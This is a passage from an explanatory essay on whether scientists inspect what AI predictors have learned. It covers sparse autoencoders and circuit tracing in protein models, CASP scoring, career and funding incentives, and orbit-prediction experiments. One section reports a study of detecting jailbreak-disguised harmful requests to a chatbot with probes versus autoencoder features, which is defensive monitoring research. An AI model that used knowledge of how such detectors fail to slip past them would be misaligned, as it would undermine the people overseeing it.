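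By this rule, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. But there were 32 times as many features as neurons, so the shares that matched were closer, at up to 25 percent of features and 14 percent of neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence, since the features covered up to 143 and the neurons only 15. When Simon and Zou repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, they found hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for the more complex biological concepts, so the matches did not come simply from having many features to choose from.

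Swiss-Prot annotations provided labels for fewer than 20 percent of the features across the layers. For a sample of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou asked the language model Claude to describe what activated each one, and then to predict its activity on new proteins from the description. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72. But Claude also had the Swiss-Prot entries for those proteins, so this method too depends on what biologists have already written down.

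Existing annotations can still help researchers find missing ones. One feature marks a position in the Nudix motif, a pattern found in a family of enzymes. It activated strongly on a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but a different database lists the motif in that protein. Simon and Zou had found an omission in Swiss-Prot, though the fact itself was not new to science.

### Concepts that nobody has named

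Features that match no known biological function are the most likely to contain something new, but also the most likely to be meaningless. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that 41 to 55 percent of features in Geneformer and a similar single-cell model, scGPT, have no match in standard lists of biological functions. At least 95 percent of these unlabelled features tend to be active together with labelled ones. This is weak evidence that they are meaningful, because almost all the features fall into only 6 to 12 groups, and in groups that large nearly any feature will have labelled neighbours. The study concludes that most of the unlabelled features are probably not random noise, but that this is a long way from showing they mean something biologically.

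In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat a feature as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism if it helps to predict a protein's properties but matches no known function. A laboratory then has to test that hypothesis, whereas a reader can check a proposed label for a language model's feature in seconds.

It is also hard to know whether a tool is any good at discovery, because there is no answer key for discoveries. Beattie and colleagues got around this by hiding the answers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of a vision model and used the features to look for differences between subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic one another. The only labels they used were the names of the subspecies. They ranked each feature by how well its activity separated two subspecies, using

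selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the chance that a random image of one subspecies activates the feature more strongly than a random image of the other. A feature with P = 0.95 scores 0.9, and a useless one with P = 0.5 scores zero. The top features included wing markings that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart.

The model had been given no information about those markings, so the method could in principle find markings that experts have missed. Beattie and colleagues say it has not yet done so, and describe finding unknown phenomena as future work. Experts can also see what a feature corresponds to in a butterfly photograph, as they can in text but less easily in a protein sequence.

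### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder shows a researcher which features are active at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. To study that computation, she can use a transcoder, a method that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda applied to language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Both tools have an encoder, a long list of features and a decoder, but *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, describes how their tasks differ. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer, and researchers can trace which features in one layer activate which features in later ones. They call such a chain a circuit.

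Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, built a system called ProtoMech for the same small version of ESM-2. It predicts each layer's output from the features of that layer and all the layers before it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ) + b(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activities in layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) is the decoder that carries them to layer ℓ. The group replaced the corresponding parts of ESM-2 with ProtoMech and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In sorting proteins into families, ESM-2 had an average F1 score of 0.92 and ProtoMech had 0.82, or 89 percent of the original. A version that treated each layer separately scored only 0.50. In predicting the effects of mutations, ProtoMech kept 82 percent of the original performance. Most features were unnecessary for any one task. Circuits with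 fewer than 1 percent of them kept 79 percent of the performance on protein families and 74 percent on mutations.

In the circuit for kinases, a feature in layer 1 activates on the amino acid arginine, whose letter is R. It feeds a feature in layer 3 that activates on HRD. In layer 5, one feature marks the pocket that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, and another marks a loop that holds the ATP in place. The group also studied a mutation that ruins a protein. When they replaced the tryptophan at position 43 in GB1, a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, two tryptophan features switched off and a feature for contacts between water-repelling amino acids became weaker. From these changes, one could propose that the mutation damages both binding and stability. The older methods rarely produced such testable statements, although biochemists already knew the answer in this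 case.

ProtoMech still replaces only some of ESM-2's components. It takes the outputs of the attention steps from the original model, because errors built up quickly when the group replaced those as well. It also needed 28 million parameters to imitate a model with 8 million, and the number of decoders grows with the square of the depth. Six layers need 21 decoders, while 48 layers, the depth of AlphaFold 2's trunk, would need 1,176. The group interpreted the features by hand and, as the AMIR Lab acknowledges in its account of the work, could recognise only what biology has already described.

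In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, other researchers have since extended the approach to ProGen3, a model that generates new proteins. But the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes methods of this kind as labour-intensive and still largely limited to small or simplified models, with no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

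### The price of a label

If a model has tens of thousands of features and most are uninteresting, much of the work of studying it is finding the few worth a biologist's time. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, found some features that pointed to known causes of stability and others that pointed to new candidates, but the researchers had to work out by hand what each one meant.

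Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to automate the search in the folding model Boltz-1. For each feature, they showed a language model five short stretches of protein, four that activated the feature and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the language model was right at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing. Of 141 features from a middle layer, 17 passed.

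Sparse autoencoders come out differently each time they are trained, so to do better, the researchers trusted a feature more if a similar one also appeared in two other training runs. Only 17 of the 141 features met their threshold, and 9 of those passed the test. This cut the number of evaluations per success by a factor of 4.4, to 1.9.

Jedryszek and Crook report that the filter threw away nearly half of the features that would have passed. Of the five passing features that marked functional sites, it kept only one, discarding a feature for the histidine in the HRD motif and all three zinc-binding features. A simpler filter, which selected features that activate mostly on one type of amino acid, did at least as well. It found 14 of the 17 with 1.8 evaluations each and did not need the extra training runs, which would probably have used more compute than the first filter saved. The simpler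 filter may have worked partly because the language model also relied mostly on amino acid types. A mechanical rule that compared only the highlighted letters was slightly more accurate than the language model.

More promisingly, the study turned each description into a prediction and checked it against existing annotations. For example, a feature that supposedly marks zinc-binding sites should activate more often on histidines that bind zinc than on other histidines. Of the 16 testable claims about biological context, 11 held up. These checks rely on known biology and don't show that Boltz-1 uses the features, but they can catch a wrong label before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

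The study also shows how immature the tools are. At first the odd-one-out test failed even on features that the pair knew to be simple, because the language model had room for only 16 tokens (word fragments) in its answer. When they allowed 512, its accuracy on those features rose from 17 to 97 percent. Someone who had stopped at the first result might have concluded that the features were meaningless.

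### Could scientists have managed with the old tools?

Saliency maps and probes existed for years before sparse autoencoders, but few scientists used them to discover anything. Scientists may not have been very interested in what their models had learned, or, as defenders of the tools explanation can argue, these methods may have been bad at discovery. We would expect scientists to rarely use them in either case.

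Immature tools are a weaker explanation for why the recent work on protein-folding models came so late. Lu and colleagues copied internal activity from one protein to another, and Mehta shrank and blurred the weights of AlphaFold 2. Neither experiment needed a sparse autoencoder, and Mehta's could have been run as soon as AlphaFold 2's weights were public. Lu and colleagues started from known concepts, such as hairpins and electric charge, but they still learned something new about when and how the models use them. If biologists had badly wanted such findings in 2022, the tools would not have stopped them. Immature tools can therefore explain the lack of systematic searches for new concepts, but not the whole delay.

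### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Even the newer tools may not be good enough. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the detector's training data. A linear probe on the model's raw activity was nearly perfect. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Extra training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the rebuilt activity x̂ than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information.

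This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had also found that simple baselines detected concepts as well as sparse autoencoders did. Peng and colleagues report that, in that study's main experiment, classifiers using sparse features did not beat classifiers using the raw activity across 113 tasks, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy.

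Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they apply to a different task. In the failed tests, the researcher chooses a concept and the tool has to detect it or make the model express it, which she can also do by training a probe or writing a prompt. If she instead wants to find out which concepts explain an outcome, for example why some headlines attract more clicks, she can't train a probe because she doesn't yet know what to label. Sparse autoencoders give her a list of candidate concepts.

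This is a good explanation of why the results differ, but it is less encouraging for science than it may seem. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to her question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Learning that surprise predicts clicks is useful even though everybody knows what surprise is. A biologist hoping to find a mechanism that nobody has described needs more than this, and she can't recognise such a mechanism by reading a few examples.

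Simpler methods can also compete with sparse autoencoders at discovery. Smith and colleagues found autoencoders helpful for spotting accidental patterns in the training data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless requests, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on such problems without them. An autoencoder can also rebuild a model's activity fairly well and still miss most of what a scientist would want to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, despite accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

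By October 2026 the two sides had moved closer. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of language models. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and find sparse autoencoders more compelling when a researcher wants a detailed set of features to reuse for discovery or for comparing many questions. Peng and colleagues hold a similar position, and Smith and colleagues had themselves listed exploratory uses among those they still thought worthwhile.

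Lamsiyah and colleagues are stricter about what counts as evidence. They rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts a feature's activity on new ones. Strong support requires near misses and counterexamples, which show that the label fits this feature better than similar ones. On this scale, the best InterPLM labels have moderate support. Claims about how a model reached its answer need more evidence than a successful intervention, because changing a feature can alter the answer through a route that the model does not normally use.

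The tools explanation could still be right. If sparse autoencoders are still poor at finding new concepts, that is a reason to think scientists lack adequate tools even now. But it would also be harder to credit sparse autoencoders with any recent increase in inspection.

### When inspection should increase

If immature tools were the main obstacle, scientists should begin inspecting their models soon after usable tools reach their field, even if journals and funders don't change what they reward. This should happen first where models are small and open and there are many annotations to match features against, so earlier for proteins than for single-cell biology. It should speed up as labelling features takes less work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly expects interpretability to become accessible to more scientists as it becomes more automated.

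Papers that introduce a new tool are weak evidence of this, because the researchers may have chosen proteins mainly to show that the tool works. The evidence is stronger when biologists use an existing tool to answer a question of their own, as the researchers studying antibody stability did.

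## The case that careers and funding reward prediction

Even a biologist with good tools has to decide whether to spend a year inspecting a model, and her next job may depend on the choice. If the rewards explanation is right, her share of the finding's value (s in the inequality s × q × U > C) is too small to justify the year, even when the finding would be well worth that work for her field as a whole.

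### Credit for breaking records

According to Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah complained in 2019 that universities decided whom to hire, promote and give tenure in machine learning by counting conference papers that set benchmark records, or occasionally papers that proved theorems. A benchmark is a shared test that gives every model a comparable score.

Olah thought interpretability was attractive because it offered plenty of easy discoveries and didn't require a huge computing budget. But few people could build a career on papers that earned no academic credit, which is why he had founded the journal Distill.

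Five years later, *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) made the same complaint. Conferences ask reviewers to judge significance, relevance and novelty, but these are harder to assess than accuracy, which comes as a number, so accuracy has become a stand-in for a paper's worth. The usual hypothesis in the field is that a new method predicts better than existing ones. A study of what an existing model has learned doesn't test this hypothesis.

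Some records mean very little. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, which found that several winners beat their rivals by less than the noise in the evaluation. Karl and colleagues accept that reviewers sometimes consider interpretability as a secondary measure, and they admit some frustration over their own rejected papers. They wrote a position paper, so it is better evidence of how researchers see the system than of how often reviewers turn down good work.

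### When an employer can measure only one task

Economists have a standard model of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce it with a dispute about schools. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, expecting this to make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

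The same thing can happen to a scientist. Suppose a biologist will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. At her university's request, she spends 30 hours improving a predictor and 10 hours inspecting it. The university then begins to reward accuracy, which it can measure, and the reward works out at an amount a for each hour she spends on the predictor. If she spends p hours on prediction and n on inspection, she now wants to make this as large as possible:

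a × p − K(p + n)

K is the strain of working, which depends only on her total hours. If she moves one hour from inspection to prediction, the strain stays the same and she gains the reward *a*. She will therefore move all 10 hours, however small *a* is.

She may also work longer. Suppose a is 2, and she would need a reward of at least 0.2 to work the first hour beyond 40, 0.4 to work the second, and so on. She will stop after 10 extra hours, because she would need 2.2 for the eleventh. The university now gets 50 hours of prediction and no inspection.

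Whether this result is bad for the field depends on how valuable inspection is. If an hour of prediction is worth 1 to the field and an hour of inspection is worth 4, the total falls from 70 to 50. If an hour of inspection is also worth only 1, the total rises from 40 to 50, though she also works a longer week. The model shows how rewards can drive out valuable work, but the value of inspection has to be established separately.

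In practice the two tasks may compete only partly, since someone who is tired of one may still have energy for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the measured task in this more general case. If the measurements are accurate, it simplifies to

a = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value of a little more work on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more work on the unmeasured one, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is 0.5, the best reward is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. A university that pays the full 10 for accuracy overpays because it ignores the inspection that this displaces.

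But d can also be negative if inspecting a model helps researchers make it more accurate. If d were −0.5, for example, the best reward would be 14, and rewards for accuracy would encourage inspection too. Olah hoped that machine learning researchers would come to improve their models by first understanding them. Jumper and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they tested AlphaFold 2 with components left out. The rewards explanation therefore applies mainly to inspection that teaches people about proteins without improving the predictor.

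Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy some of their work and will do it for a fixed wage. If so, we should expect inspection from people whose income doesn't depend on the next benchmark result, such as tenured professors or independent researchers like Mehta. For everyone else, their theory favors splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured part and another does the rest. In science, this would mean posts or grants specifically for inspection.

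### How CASP keeps score

Protein scientists have an unusually good way to test predictions. CASP, the blind test that made AlphaFold 2 famous, has run every two years since 1994. Research groups receive only the amino acid sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the experimental structures. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge. More than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models in the 2024 round, according to CASP (2026).

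The best-known score is the global distance test, or GDT. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the model places within 1 ångström of their true position, and the other terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a model gets 40 percent within 1 ångström, 70 within 2, 90 within 4 and 98 within 8, its score is 74.5.

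CASP then uses these scores to rank the groups. For each target, it calculates how many standard deviations a group's score is above or below the average, and adds up the results. CASP's *TS Analysis* has the table for 2018, when DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold under the name A7D. A7D came first of 99 groups with a total of 120.4, ahead of 107.6 for the next group. Each skipped target counted as −2, so the last-placed group, which attempted only one of the 104 targets, finished on −206.

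CASP gives no score for explaining why a protein folds as it does. Participants must submit an abstract describing their methods if they want recognition from the assessors or a talk at the conference, but the abstract earns no points. CASP invites the groups with the most interesting methods to speak, as well as those with the most accurate models. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the assessors also highlight important advances in method. But these are methods of prediction, and a biologist who spent two years inspecting AlphaFold 2 and submitted no structures would not be ranked.

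It would be hard to add a score for explanation to CASP. The organisers can score a predicted structure because a laboratory will soon publish the experimental one, but they will have no similar answer for checking an explanation of why the protein folds that way. They do score other things, such as how well groups estimate the accuracy of their own models, but they can check those estimates against the experimental structures too.

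A high ranking in an international protein structure prediction contest brings prestige far beyond the field. In November 2026, Mao and Yang reported for China's state news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places. They called the contest the Olympics of the field. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of the structures they produce. This is a sensible way to win, but anyone who wanted to learn about folding from EnsembleFold would have to inspect several engines and the step that chooses between them.

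A benchmark can also determine when people consider a problem finished. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (August 2026) reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, with many of the moves dating back more than a year. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, was not surprised. He said DeepMind had chosen protein structure because the company could show cleanly whether it had succeeded.

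DeepMind had largely solved structure prediction but had barely started on understanding AlphaFold. Neither Moult nor Marks was talking about studying what the model had learned, though, and the unsolved problems Moult listed were further things to predict, such as how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them.

Similar contests are spreading through biology. The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* mentions prizes for work on virtual cells, ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Where the targets are as clear as CASP's, these prizes may speed up progress in prediction, and they will give young scientists another reason to work on it.

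### The careers of scientists who use AI

The largest study of how AI affects scientific careers is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and checked its labels against those of experts. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent.

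Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI took an estimated 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. Hao and colleagues think the advantage probably comes from better modelling and prediction, which leads to better results on recognised benchmarks. This fits well with the explanation that careers and funding reward prediction.

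Their other main finding is that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. They turned each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI study were 22 percent less likely to cite one another. Scientists who use AI seem to gather around popular problems that have plenty of data.

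However, these are associations. Ambitious scientists, or those in rich laboratories, may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot. The productivity and citation advantages remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused them. An earlier version of the study also gave quite different figures. It found that AI users published 67 percent more papers, received three times as many citations and led teams four years sooner. Both versions found advantages for AI users, but the size of those advantages evidently depends on how one measures them.

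A bigger problem for the rewards explanation is that the study compares scientists who use AI with scientists who don't. A scientist who trains a sparse autoencoder on a protein model also uses AI, so her paper would probably be among the 310,957. If inspection brought more citations than prediction, these figures would not show it. To test the explanation, someone would have to compare the careers of scientists who build predictors with those of scientists who inspect them.

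### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that science was already rewarding the wrong thing before it adopted AI. They report that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress seems to have stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

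They cite several kinds of evidence for this. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by then. About 90 percent of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50 percent by 2015. An economic study found that output per researcher had fallen in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine.

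Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that all these measures are flawed. By one popular measure, the AlphaFold paper did not disrupt its field. A longer wait for a Nobel prize might only reflect a longer queue. Still, it would be surprising if every measure were wrong in the same direction.

They blame part of the problem on careers. Universities can count papers and grants, but they can recognise real progress only in hindsight, too late for tenure decisions. A new measure would not necessarily help, because scientists would work to improve their score on it.

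Their best example of how this affects understanding comes from pure mathematics. As a young man, William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians began advising students to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought that many good questions remained. But his papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, so they had little reason to spend years understanding work whose most famous results had already been proved. AlphaFold 2 may have had a similar effect on protein folding, because anyone who worked out what the model had learned would be explaining a result already credited to DeepMind.

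In *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the offices of two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that other sciences could pick up machine learning's habit of judging work by benchmarks. They advise the government not to create more incentives to adopt AI, since scientists already have plenty. They also accept that the gap between production and progress opened before AI was widespread. The gap therefore can't be used to show that rewards for prediction are to blame, but it is evidence that science can reward the wrong work for a long time.

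*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of why such a system might last even if most people in it would prefer another. In the model, authors choose between safe papers that suit reviewers and exploratory work of uncertain value, while reviewers choose between careful reading and shortcuts. Suppose a safe paper is worth 1 point less to an author than exploratory work if every reviewer is careful, and 1 point more if every reviewer takes shortcuts. Safe papers then become the better choice for authors once more than half of reviews rely on shortcuts. If safe papers are also quicker to write, reviewers have more to read and take more shortcuts.

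Liu and colleagues show that a field can settle into either pattern under the same rules. Temporary support for careful reviewing can have a permanent effect if it moves enough people to the better pattern. Their numbers are illustrative, and they focus more on AI-written papers than on interpretability. But inspecting a model is exploratory in their sense, because nobody can tell in advance whether the model has learned anything new.

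### What funders ask for

The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme, is the largest recent test of what governments want from AI in science. In March 2026 the department announced $293 million for teams that would use new AI models on more than 20 national challenges (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and large teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Launches $293M Genesis Mission Funding Call for AI-Driven National Challenges*).

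The department wants teams to achieve what it calls "AI advantage" and will build the resulting models, workflows and data into the wider programme, according to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *New RFA Genesis Mission Transforming Science and Energy with AI*. MIT's *DOE Genesis Webinar AI Summary* (2026), an AI-written summary of the department's webinar, adds that the small teams must define metrics for this advantage and face a decision after about six months on whether to continue.

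A team could try to meet these terms by inspecting a model, but it would have six months to find something and quantify it, while a team that builds a predictor can report its accuracy. The $293 million covers the whole call, so we can't tell from it how much will go to inspection. The programme could still help inspectors later, since they need trained models to study. The department plans to update the topics for a second competition in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), so it could soon ask for inspection explicitly.

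CASP also receives public money, through the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which sponsors the centre that runs it. But when Hao and colleagues looked at why some topics attract more AI research than others, they found that funding priority made almost no difference. The amount of available data seemed to matter much more. Scientists may choose prediction because a large data set is available, whether or not a funder has asked for predictions.

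Private investors have been more generous to interpretability. In 2025, Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting neural networks, announced a $50 million investment from a group that included the AI company Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The second investment was about half the size of the Genesis call.

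Goodfire treats scientific discovery as one of the main parts of its business. Its *Our Series B* (2026) argues that specialised models in biology and materials science have learned things that scientists don't know, and that interpretability can extract that knowledge. *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* (PYMNTS) quotes the company as calling interpretability "the core toolkit for digital biology". Goodfire sells such tools, so it would be expected to say this. It also works on controlling how AI models behave, so the $200 million is not all for science, and investors may care mostly about the other uses.

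### Low rewards or low value

Scientists have long admired explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples of great progress, plate tectonics and the discovery that the planets go round the sun, are both explanations. Molecular biologists build careers on working out mechanisms. More than 99 percent of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study didn't use AI, so most scientists don't need an AI predictor to get published.

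But this admiration is for explanations of nature, and someone who inspects a protein model has, at first, only a claim about the model. A laboratory has to test whether the claim is true of proteins, and the people who run that experiment will expect much of the credit. The person who inspected the model could therefore get little credit, even in a field that values understanding highly.

A more serious objection is that scientists may get little credit for inspection because it is worth little. If so, U is low as well as s, and the competitiveness explanation accounts for why scientists put prediction first. Journal editors and hiring committees make mistakes, but they try to recognise useful research, so they would probably have noticed if inspection had often led to new drugs or better experiments.

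The rewards explanation doesn't fit DeepMind well. Its researchers had AlphaFold 2 and its weights before anyone else, and they didn't need tenure. DeepMind also launched a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, that could have profited from new knowledge about proteins. Yet the AlphaFold 2 paper has only a short section on what happens inside the model, and DeepMind later moved the team to other work.

This is some evidence that DeepMind expected to learn little from inspecting the model. But companies also want prestige. Scientific American reports that AlphaFold brought Google much prestige and little direct revenue, and Moult's account suggests that DeepMind chose the problem partly to show the world a clear success. A finding about the inside of the model would have been much less visible. The tools for inspecting models were also poor in 2021, so DeepMind may have been right to stop even if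 it valued the knowledge.

Goodfire's funding is evidence against this case, since its investors expect somebody to pay for inspection. But the funding shows only that they think U might be high, and they could be wrong. They also invested after sparse autoencoders had attracted wide attention, so better tools may be why they invested.

### Where rewards should make a difference

If rewards were the main obstacle, scientists should inspect models wherever someone pays for or requires it, even with limited tools. A hospital regulator might demand evidence of what a diagnostic model responds to, or a funder might offer grants only for studying existing models. Scientists would then use saliency maps and probes despite their limitations. Better tools could still increase inspection, but we would expect the largest increase among people who are paid to do it or have secure jobs.

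Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that people will do more unmeasured work when measured work is no longer rewarded. Once predictors are close to perfect on a benchmark, researchers have little room to improve on them, so some should turn to studying what the models have learned. Predictors of single-protein structures reached this point around 2020. The five-year wait that followed therefore counts somewhat against the rewards explanation, unless researchers moved to a new contest, as many could have. CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in 2024, and for 2026 they chose targets on which deep learning still does badly, such as antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise.

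A funder could test this explanation by offering grants for inspecting predictors that scientists already use, and letting applicants choose the tools. If biologists who had never done such work sent good applications, low rewards had probably been holding them back. If hardly anyone applied, or if the winners found nothing that other biologists wanted, a larger share of the credit would not have helped.

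## Whether accurate predictors contain knowledge worth extracting

A grant for inspecting a predictor achieves nothing if the predictor has learned nothing worth finding. All three explanations take for granted that something is there. In the inequality s × q × U > C, the chance of a finding (q) is really a product:

q = k × t

Let k be the chance that the model has learned something useful that people don't already know, and t the chance that the available tools would reveal it. Suppose a finding is worth 100, an attempt costs 4 and the inspector receives the full value. If k is 0.2, raising t from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the expected value of an attempt from 2 to 10, which makes it worthwhile. If k is 0.02, an attempt isn't worthwhile even with perfect tools, because its expected value is only 2.

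Nobody can measure k directly, because that would require already knowing what there is to discover. Researchers instead train models on systems that scientists already understand well and check whether the models have learned what scientists know about those systems.

### A model that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary motion because astronomers learned to predict it before they could explain it. Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them very precisely. Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

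F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The group simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from earlier ones. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

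To find out whether the model had also learned Newton's mechanics, the group tested it on a new task. A few examples fit many patterns, so any learner has to favour some patterns over others. A model that works with masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn about forces. The group therefore fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the forces at 1 percent of the points along the orbits in our solar system. The model then predicted the forces at the remaining points badly.

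They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems. To see what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. Three of them, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), left out distance.

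For comparison, the group gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on the method's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information, and the transformer failed because of what it had or hadn't learned beforehand.

In a similar experiment, models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello predicted legal moves almost perfectly. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it got squares wrong, but its reconstruction often allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. This suggests that the model had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

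### Whether the test erased the answer

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may destroy what researchers want to measure. Internò's team instead left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

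A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had already done much of the force calculation. Fine-tuning weakened the model's representation of speed and distance, but not of mass. The group blames the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

Still, the formula they recovered contains a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass, so it is not quite Newton's law. The probe's readings were also wrong by about 25 percent on average, although the model predicted the planets' positions almost exactly.

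Vafa and colleagues asked whether the model would use forces to learn something new, while Internò and colleagues asked whether a person could read the forces from it. For knowledge extraction, it is enough that a person can read them. But the probe had to learn from examples of the true force, which an astronomer in Kepler's time would not have had.

### Which law the training favours

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the original failure to how Vafa and colleagues had trained their model. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at first it had no information that symbols 3,000 and 3,001 stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, its internal map of space was badly scrambled at short range, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate 1/r² accurately.

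Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding a little noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to correct for errors.

They also varied how much of the orbit the model could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

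next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only two positions can't trace out a curve, so it has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. With two positions, a linear probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the model had learned Kepler's method. The R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998.

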